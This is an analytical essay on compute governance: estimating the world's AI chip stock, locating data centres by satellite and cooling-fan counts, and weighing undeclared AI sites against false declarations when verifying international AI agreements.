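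Other makers' sales are harder to estimate. Epoch AI bases its Google figures on estimates of how much the company pays its supplier Broadcom and what each chip costs. It relies on outside analysts for Huawei. It is least confident about Amazon, because it has little more than one company disclosure, a few analysts' estimates and what it knows about Amazon's largest data centres.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals for many of its figures, and most span a factor of about two. The world total should be more accurate than the figure for any one chip, since some errors will cancel. The total leaves out smaller chipmakers and doesn't subtract retired chips.

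### Counting fans

Epoch AI's database of large data centres covered 13 sites, all in the United States, when it launched in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put their capacity at about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of all the capacity chipmakers had delivered. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of world capacity, according to *AI data centers*, also by Epoch AI.

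By the end of November the database had 99 sites, but the estimated share it covered had barely changed, at 46%. It is hard to raise that share because the world's stock of AI chips is growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or about a third every quarter. A list that covered half the world's chips in September and then added nothing would cover less than 40% by December.

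The 46% comes with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI has to estimate the chips at each site as well as the world total. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the data-centre database describes the usual steps:

1. Analysts find the site through news, company announcements, other databases or satellite images.
2. They count the cooling units outside the buildings and measure the fans. A statistical model based on hundreds of cooling products converts these into the heat that the equipment can remove.
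3. From the heat they work out the site's IT power.
4. They guess the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time, and divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the other equipment.

For a site with 100 MW of IT power and chips that draw 1 kW each, the analysts might add 74% to each chip's draw to cover the rest of the server and the network. Each chip would then need 1.74 kW, so the site could power about 57,000 chips.

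Estimates based on cooling equipment can be very accurate, but misidentifying the equipment can make them badly wrong. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers, each with two large fans, implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

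Epoch AI says that its estimate of a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. With that margin, the example site could have between 41,000 and 80,000 chips, assuming their type was guessed correctly. The cooling equipment also shows only how many chips the building could support, because the fans look the same from above even if the owner has filled only half the racks.

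Large revisions are also common. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gave a capacity of 946 MW for Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised this to 1,246 MW. At the site's current ratio of chips to power, the extra 300 MW would support about 355,000 H100-equivalents. The site may have grown, or the analysts may have found better evidence about existing capacity.

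The total and the list also depend partly on each other. Epoch AI uses its estimates of chip ownership, which come from the sales data, to guess which chips are at a site, and it uses Amazon's data centres to set a minimum for Amazon's chip total. An error in one estimate can therefore carry over into the other and make the two agree better than they should.

### Unlocated is not hidden

An unlocated chip is one that researchers have counted as sold but have not traced to a known site. It may not be in a data centre. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which can be a firm that assembles servers. The server then has to reach its owner, who may need weeks or months to install it. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation took three months, or about 12 million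 if it took six.

Other chips are in data centres that Epoch AI deliberately leaves out. It mostly covers sites that opened in 2024 or later and will have at least about 100 MW of IT power when complete, although it accepts smaller ones outside the United States. A 40 MW site in Ohio could therefore be missing from the database even if its owner made no attempt to hide it. Epoch AI acknowledges that such sites could together hold a significant share of the world's chips.

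Some large buildings are also hard to assess from above. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

Researchers often know who has a chip even when they don't know where it is. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The five leading AI developers were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents that December, if the middle estimates for each are right. The 13 sites that Epoch AI had located a month earlier held 2.5 million. Even if those developers had used every chip at the 13 sites, about 3.6 million more would have been at sites Epoch AI had not yet located.

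An inspector with legal powers could simply ask these companies for addresses. A buyer whom nobody has identified would be much harder to pursue.

### Smuggled chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so smugglers buy them in other countries and ship them to China. Nvidia records the first sale, so a smuggled chip is normally included in the world total, but the ownership figures list it under a buyer who no longer has it. Epoch AI doesn't count smuggled chips in its estimate of Chinese computing capacity, so that estimate is probably too low.

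Smuggling could distort comparisons between countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in its database and China had 15%. Owners of smuggled chips have a reason not to publicise them, so China's real share could be higher. According to the same study, a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it, because many companies rent out their computers over the internet.

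Sales data can't show how many chips smugglers have moved. If they had diverted 200,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, that would be 1% of the 20 million sold and less than a quarter of the apparent error in Epoch AI's Nvidia model. A million would be 5%, which is still small given the uncertainty in the global total, but enough for one of the largest AI data centres in the world.

A direct estimate of chip smuggling would have to start from seizures, prosecutions and offers to resell banned chips. These give a minimum, and analysts would then have to guess what share of the smuggling is detected. Brehm and Hamilton faced the same problem with Minnesota factories, although they knew where the factories were.

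### Steel in Ajman, turbines in Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, tested how much satellite images add to what companies say about their data centres. The study shows what an analyst can and can't see at two sites, but it is not an independent check on Epoch AI's database, because the author had worked on that database.

In October 2024 Khazna, a data-centre company, announced it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A satellite image from the day before supports this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed soil inside it. The following April, Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April, 18 days before that announcement, shows bare ground where the eastern part of the building would go.

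Eighteen days is long enough to leave some doubt, but the later images are better evidence. They show workers still laying the foundations in late May and June, and some of the eastern foundation exposed on 22 August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but if it meant the building's frame, the announcement was at least four months early.

The opening date also slipped. Khazna first said that the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025, then said that the initial phase would be finished in December 2026. A count based on the first announcement would have included 100 MW of capacity in 2025 that did not exist. Relying on announcements can therefore lead to overcounting sites as well as undercounting them.

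At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, by contrast, there were more gas turbines than the company had permits for. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from a light aircraft in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12.

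The study takes the October image as proof that xAI was complying. The image is good evidence of how many turbines were there that day, but a visible-light image can't show whether a turbine is running. Someone who already suspected the site discovered the problem by paying for a flight over it, not from satellite images.

The researchers also used the images to estimate the site's power supply. The local utility had said that one substation would provide 150 MW. A newer one nearby was about the same size, so they inferred that it would also provide about 150 MW, which the utility's own figures later confirmed. The estimate based on cooling equipment was much less precise, at 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

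In both cases the analysts knew where to look. The Ajman site had two fenced construction yards in May 2024, months before Khazna's announcement, but nothing in the image showed that they were for a data centre. The study concludes that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because many of the buildings look like warehouses. Infrared images, which show heat, may eventually help. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take them at a resolution of 3.5 metres.

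### Fifteen million chips, less the ones accounted for

The November 2025 figures are the best for a full subtraction because Epoch AI published a world total together with a total for chips with known locations. The table starts with the 15 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had delivered and subtracts everything with an ordinary explanation, first using small allowances and then large ones.

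| Million H100-equivalents | Small allowances | Large allowances |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| At the 13 located sites | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Not yet installed | −1.3 | −4.0 |
| Retired | 0 | −0.6 |
| Spare or broken | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| At smaller sites | −2.7 | −4.8 |
| Left over | 8.2 | 2.3 |

The allowance for uninstalled chips is either one or three months' sales, based on the roughly 4 million chips a quarter that Epoch AI's figures imply for mid-2025. The larger allowance for retirements counts every chip sold by the end of 2022 as retired. Epoch AI thinks chips last three to six years, so few sold after 2022 would have worn out.

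The last two allowances in the table are guesses that 2% or 5% of all chips were spare or broken, and that smaller sites held a fifth or a half of the chips in use. Nobody has measured the smaller sites' share, and it greatly affects the result.

The leftover 2.3 to 8.2 million H100-equivalents mainly reflect how much work Epoch AI had left to do, and were not in secret data centres. In late 2025 its database contained only 13 sites, all American, and it has since added 86 more. The leading developers' 3.6 million unlocated H100-equivalents would alone more than explain the lower figure.

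The error in this subtraction is much larger than a single training site. The two leftover figures differ by 5.9 million H100-equivalents, or about 12 times the capacity of Amazon's campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses. That campus had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and was among the largest in the world.

Better information about small sites would narrow the gap, but the world total would still be uncertain. In November 2025 Epoch AI put deliveries at roughly 15 million. Six months later it put sales up to the end of September 2025 at about 16 million. Some of this difference may be rounding, but it equals the number of chips at two campuses the size of the one in Indiana. Researchers could notice that one such campus was missing only if they knew the world total to within about 3% and had located nearly every other chip.

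Epoch AI now covers many more sites, but the largest sites have also grown. Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as the Indiana campus had a year earlier. That is at most about 7% of the world's stock, which must now be larger than the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. The confidence interval for the database's coverage is 49 percentage points wide, so if Colossus 2 had been built in secret, the estimate of the world's unlocated chips would not have looked unusual.

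A smaller secret site would be even harder to notice. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI assessed in November 2026, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or well under 1% of the world's stock. Subtraction will not reveal a site of that size, but recording each chip as it leaves the factory might. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect tracking chips to be more reliable than looking for secret data centres.

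## Whether an undeclared AI site matters more than a false declaration

No international agreement yet requires governments to declare their AI data centres, so there are no filings or omissions to study. Researchers have instead tried to work out what inspectors would have to check under such an agreement and where they would be most likely to fail. Several think checking for undeclared sites would be the hardest part. Whether those sites would leave the biggest gap in verification also depends on how many chips they could hold and how much cheating could go undetected at declared sites.

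### Four claims to verify

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, imagine rules for anyone with thousands of advanced AI chips. Owners would confidentially declare their *clusters*, meaning groups of chips under one controller, and users would declare what they do with them. Inspectors would then have to verify four claims:

| Claim | How it could be false | Type of failure |
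|---|---|---|
| Declared uses are accurate | A company trains a large model and reports a small one | Misreporting |
| Declared uses follow the rules | A company truthfully reports a training run that lacked a required approval | Neither, since the filing is true |
| Declared clusters have no other large uses | A company leaves a three-month training run out of its report | Misreporting |
| There are no undeclared clusters | An owner declares nothing, or leaves one cluster off its list | Nonfiling, or misreporting if the owner declared other clusters |

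If all four claims are true, nobody has used a large number of chips to break the rules. Even a complete and accurate registry can be full of violations, as the second row shows.

An undeclared cluster can be at a declared site. Baker and colleagues distinguish between clusters hidden inside known AI data centres and clusters that stand alone. In a known data centre, inspectors already have the address and may only need to check another room.

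They also argue that a set of checks is about as good as its weakest one, because a cheat has to get past only one and will choose the one least likely to catch it. If inspectors would detect violations of three claims 90% of the time and of a fourth 30% of the time, they would catch a careful cheat about 30% of the time, well below the average of 75%. If the check for undeclared clusters is the weakest, those clusters are the main problem even if nobody has built any yet.

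The exception, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge, is that small violations can add up. If each check ignores anything below 5,000 chips, a company could keep 4,000 at an undeclared site and secretly use another 4,000 at a declared one, for a total of 8,000. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit. With limits of 2,500, the two violations together would stay below 5,000.

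### The case against the missing site

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that finding hidden computing capacity determines whether verification succeeds, because inspectors can only check sites they have found. Once they have found a site, they can install cameras and power meters, check what the chips are computing, or rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gives the same result. If they still have doubts, they can have the power cut off and keep checking that it stays off.

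One such building might also be enough to defeat the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which would set a limit on training. The strictest would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, another those above 10²⁵, and two those above 10²⁷. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, which is realistic for an H100, a hidden site would reach those limits in the following times:

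| Limit on a training run | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 9½ months |

An undeclared AI site that completes one prohibited training run may have done most of what the agreement was supposed to prevent, even if every other entry in the registry is accurate. A factory missing from a pollution inventory does a different kind of harm, because its omission makes the national total too low by only the amount that factory emits.

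The owners of such a site would also probably know about the rule. In Minnesota, the factories that failed to report pollution were mostly small and probably didn't know they had to. But 100,000 AI chips at $30,000 each cost $3 billion, and an owner with that much to spend can afford lawyers who know the filing requirements. Most owners who didn't file at this scale would be avoiding the registry deliberately, like the makers of CFC-11 in eastern China, who stayed off every list while officials inspected the declared producers.

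All of this gives a cheat a good reason to prefer an undeclared site. It is weaker evidence about whether the cheat could build one and keep it secret long enough to use it.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with undeclared sites for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't use civilian nuclear material to make weapons. In the 1980s it regularly inspected the material Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place in uninspected buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad that the agency had been visiting for years.

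Until then the agency had mostly checked whether declared material was where the state said it was (*correctness*). After Iraq it put much more effort into checking whether the state had declared everything it should have (*completeness*). In 1997 its board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information about a state's nuclear activities and access to more places.

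Confirming that states have declared all their nuclear material has been slow. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards, its system of inspections and other checks, in 190 states. Of these, 137 had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their nuclear material, and an Additional Protocol. The agency concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

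In the latest count, from the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the IAEA's board in June, the number of states with the stronger conclusion for 2025 was still 75. The agency was evaluating 63 others that had both agreements in force. Nearly three decades after the board approved the protocol, the agency can vouch for completeness in just over half of the states that have accepted the tools for checking it.

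A missing conclusion is not evidence of a secret programme. The agency could not reach one for Ukraine, for example, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some of its declared material. Other states may be partway through a long evaluation. The count is a better measure of the work needed to rule out hidden activity than of the amount of hidden activity.

Exempting states that supposedly have little to declare also makes it hard to check that they have little. States with very little nuclear material can sign a protocol that suspends many of the usual duties, and the original version suspends even the initial report of all the material they hold. According to the IAEA, this significantly affects its ability to draw a credible conclusion about those states. The European Union says the agency can't draw any such conclusion. An AI agreement that excused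 countries with few chips from declaring them would have the same problem.

Declared nuclear material has also caused concern, however. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared locations (IAEA board resolution, 2026). A year later, one of the agency's most pressing worries was material that Iran had declared. The head of the IAEA (2026) told the board in June that inspectors had been unable to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium for a year. Iraq, too, planned in 1990 to take enriched uranium for a bomb from reactor fuel it had declared, because its secret plants would not produce enough in time.

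Uranium enrichment is also easier to interpret than computing. A secret enrichment plant is incriminating as soon as someone finds it, but a hall full of AI chips could be used to train a prohibited model or to answer customers' questions. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares missile silos, which are large, fixed and have only one use, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI clusters fall in between, because the buildings are easy to see but it is hard to tell what they are being used for.

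### Is a big site really so hard to find?

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 100,000 H100s needs about 100 MW of power. It also needs extensive cooling equipment, and people to build and run it. They think satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, as long as nobody is trying to hide them. They estimate from earlier research that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres of that size, which inspectors could conceivably check one by one.

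The evidence for the 10 MW figure is a test of one program, made by Joshua Clymer, that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. This is a reasonable test of whether a large data centre looks different from other buildings. Searching a whole country is harder because even a low error rate produces many false alarms. If a country has 50,000 large buildings and the program wrongly flags 1% of them, inspectors have to rule out 500 warehouses, factories and other buildings. The Federation of American Scientists may therefore also be right in concluding that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch.

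Koopmanschap and Barten are much less confident about deliberately hidden sites. They say nobody could fully rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the larger one would be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that they have not fully investigated deliberate hiding and that its limits are very uncertain.

People who know about a secret site may be more likely to reveal it than satellites. If 500 people know and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is about 92%. With 20 people, it is under 10%. A large site is therefore more likely to be reported than a small one, though a government that vets and threatens its staff can reduce each person's chance of talking. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear largely for this reason.

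### Two million chips and a false label

The case that false declarations matter more depends more on how much computing power known owners have than on finding hidden sites. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to their owners, though often not to a particular site. If those owners secretly used 1% of their chips for prohibited work, that would be 157,000 chips, more than in a 100,000-chip hidden site.

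Lying about use may be easier than hiding a building, because a chip looks the same from outside whatever it is computing. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and exactly what they are running. War on the Rocks points out that the answers could also reveal which facilities do military work and how a leading AI developer organises its most valuable process. So even governments and companies that are complying have good reason to refuse some of these requests.

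An inspector may know exactly where a data centre is but have permission to learn very little about it. Arms-control negotiators faced a similar problem in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would have helped settle doubtful cases, but they would also have created opportunities for spying. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

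Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their computing goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. He argues that nearly any restriction on AI research would need something like this, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. His argument applies equally to chips at an undeclared site and to unmonitored chips at a declared one.

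Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a rule under which a company cuts research on making AI more capable from 66% of its computing to 20%. The company could appear to comply by relabelling some of that research. Dean and Larsen think the basic reporting method would not withstand determined cheating, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a company with 2 million chips could still disguise the work of 120,000.

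The equipment for stronger checks is mostly unfinished. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that until much more research is done, cheaters could get around both the security features in chips and the monitoring devices attached to chips. For now, inspectors would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, for known sites as well as hidden ones.

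The importance of false reports of use also depends on how strict the agreement is. If it orders every large data centre to switch off, a power meter can expose a false claim about a known site, and undeclared sites become most of the remaining problem. If data centres may keep running for permitted purposes, inspectors have to tell permitted work from prohibited work on millions of chips. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably have to shut data centres down and use inspectors and satellites to check compliance. He describes himself as a non-expert, but his point follows from Baker and colleagues' account of the current technology.

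### A hundred sites of a thousand chips

A cheat could also divide 100,000 chips among 100 small sites. Each would need only about 1 MW, far below the size at which satellites can reliably detect a site. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, so there would also be many more innocent sites to check.

If inspectors have a 2% chance of finding each site, and finding one does not help them find another, they have an 87% chance of finding at least one. One discovery would be enough to prove a breach, and invoices or staff at that site might lead to the others. Without such leads, though, inspectors would find only two sites on average, leaving 98,000 chips, or 98% of the total, in place.

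Whether 100 small sites are as useful as one big one depends on the work. Chips training a single model have to exchange large amounts of data, which is slower over long distances. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that new training methods will make scattered chips more useful by reducing this exchange. Running copies of a finished model is easier to divide among sites, because each copy can work by itself.

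Baker and colleagues treat scattered chips under one controller as a single cluster for this reason. A registry that exempted sites below, for example, 5,000 chips without asking who owned them would make all 100 sites lawful. American methane rules avoid a similar mistake by adding up a company's wells across a basin.

### Looking for buildings or following chips

Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for secret sites. The main argument for tracking is that very few companies can make the chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced processors. Three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could count each chip as it left and follow it to a registered data centre.

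In principle, tracking chips works as well for 100 as for 100,000, whereas searching for sites gets harder as the sites get smaller. Tracking would also give inspectors a reference list of chips, which they now lack, to check against data centres' declarations.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a version of this idea from Plan A, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and customers would need government permission to resell chips. The article compares this with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which cover factories and pharmacies without turning the country into a police state. The comparison is fair about the burden, but people still obtain those medicines illegally. Larsen (2026),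 in *Plan A*, a post published the day after the scenario, lists its feasibility among the subjects that need more research.

Under such a system, an owner that failed to declare a data centre would also have to explain what happened to the chips that a factory reported selling to it. American taxpayers are in a similar position when an employer reports their wages.

The main weakness of tracking is that it starts with new chips, so someone still has to find the ones sold before it began. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, those older chips would make up 30% of it after one year and 9% after two. Even as their share shrinks, 100,000 old chips would still be enough for a prohibited training run. An agreement that capped chip production would also make that share shrink more slowly.

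The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. Koopmanschap and Barten call finding hidden capacity the decisive problem, but they agree that if tracking succeeds, searching would be necessary only when an agreement begins. They also don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on searching, because progress there may be harder. An agreement would need both searching and tracking at first, and would rely more on tracking as the old chips wear out. Tracking would have to be very accurate to replace searching entirely, because losing track of 0.5 per cent of 20 million chips would leave 100,000 unaccounted for.

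### When the answer flips

The comparison depends on the numbers. Suppose a country has 20 declared sites of 100,000 chips each, and every site leaves 10% of its chips out of its declaration, for a total of 200,000 missing chips. If inspectors catch 80% of these, 40,000 remain unaccounted for.

Suppose there is also one undeclared site with 100,000 chips, and inspectors have a 30% chance of finding it. The expected number of chips they miss there is 0.7 × 100,000, or 70,000, which is more than the expected number they miss through all 20 false declarations together.

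Let *u* be the number of chips at the undeclared site, *p* the chance that inspectors find it, and *m* the number of chips that remain missing from the false declarations. The undeclared site matters more when *u*(1 − *p*) > *m*, or equivalently when *p* < 1 − *m*/*u*. With *u* = 100,000 and *m* = 40,000, the break-even point is 60%. If inspectors have a better than 60% chance of finding the site, the false declarations leave the larger gap.

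Changing one figure at a time moves the break-even point a long way:

| Change to the example | Chips still missing from declared sites | Undeclared site matters more if the chance of finding it is |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 40,000 | Below 60% |
| Inspectors catch 90% of the understatement | 20,000 | Below 80% |
| Inspectors catch 50% of the understatement | 100,000 | Never |
| The undeclared site has 50,000 chips | 40,000 | Below 20% |
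| The undeclared site has 300,000 chips | 40,000 | Below 87% |

The example counts missing chips but ignores false statements about what the declared chips are doing. If 3% of the country's 2 million declared-site chips were doing prohibited work under a false label, that would add 60,000 chips to the 40,000 already counted, bringing the total for false declarations to 100,000. The undeclared site could not exceed that total even if inspectors had no chance of finding it. A 3% rate is half the error that Dean and Larsen hope strong auditing could achieve, so this is probably the example's most important omission for any agreement that lets data centres keep running.

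An expected value of 70,000 also hides the two possible outcomes, which are a gap of zero if inspectors find the site and 100,000 chips if they don't. The chips left over from the false declarations are spread out, averaging 2,000 per site. If a prohibited training run needs 50,000 undeclared chips in one place, the undeclared site has a 70% chance of allowing it, while the leftover chips cannot. If the run needs only 30,000 chips and they can be anywhere, the leftover chips are always enough.

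The example also ignores the cheat's risk of being caught. Even if inspectors had only a 10% chance of noticing the understatement at each declared site, they would have an 88% chance of noticing at least one of the 20, assuming the chances are independent. A government that ordered all 20 sites to lie would probably be exposed, so it might prefer the 30% risk of hiding a single site. Twenty separate companies might well lie, because each would face only its own 10% risk.

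A hidden site of 100,000 chips could pass the limit of 10²⁵ operations in three days, so an inspector who finds it after six months would be much too late. For that limit, *p* has to be the chance of finding the site before it reaches it, which could be close to zero unless someone notices the site during construction. For the looser limit of 10²⁷, inspectors would have more than nine months.

The example also assumes that the undeclared site exists. If there is a one in five chance that anyone has built it, the expected gap falls from 70,000 chips to 14,000, well below the 40,000 from false declarations. But a government is more likely to build a secret site if it thinks nobody will find it, so neglecting the search because there seem to be no such sites could eventually lead governments to build some.

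Even with a reliable ranking, inspectors would not know where to spend their next million dollars. In the original example, raising the chance of finding the hidden site from 30% to 40% reduces the expected gap by 10,000 chips, and so does raising the share of understatement they catch from 80% to 85%. They should do whichever is cheaper, regardless of which gap is larger.

Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, but governments could start measuring them before any agreement exists. One team could search a region for large data centres without a list, while another team that already knew the locations counted how many the first team found. Auditors could plant errors in practice declarations and see how many their colleagues caught. The search would probably overestimate the chance of finding a hidden site, because the owners of the test sites would not have been trying to hide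 them.
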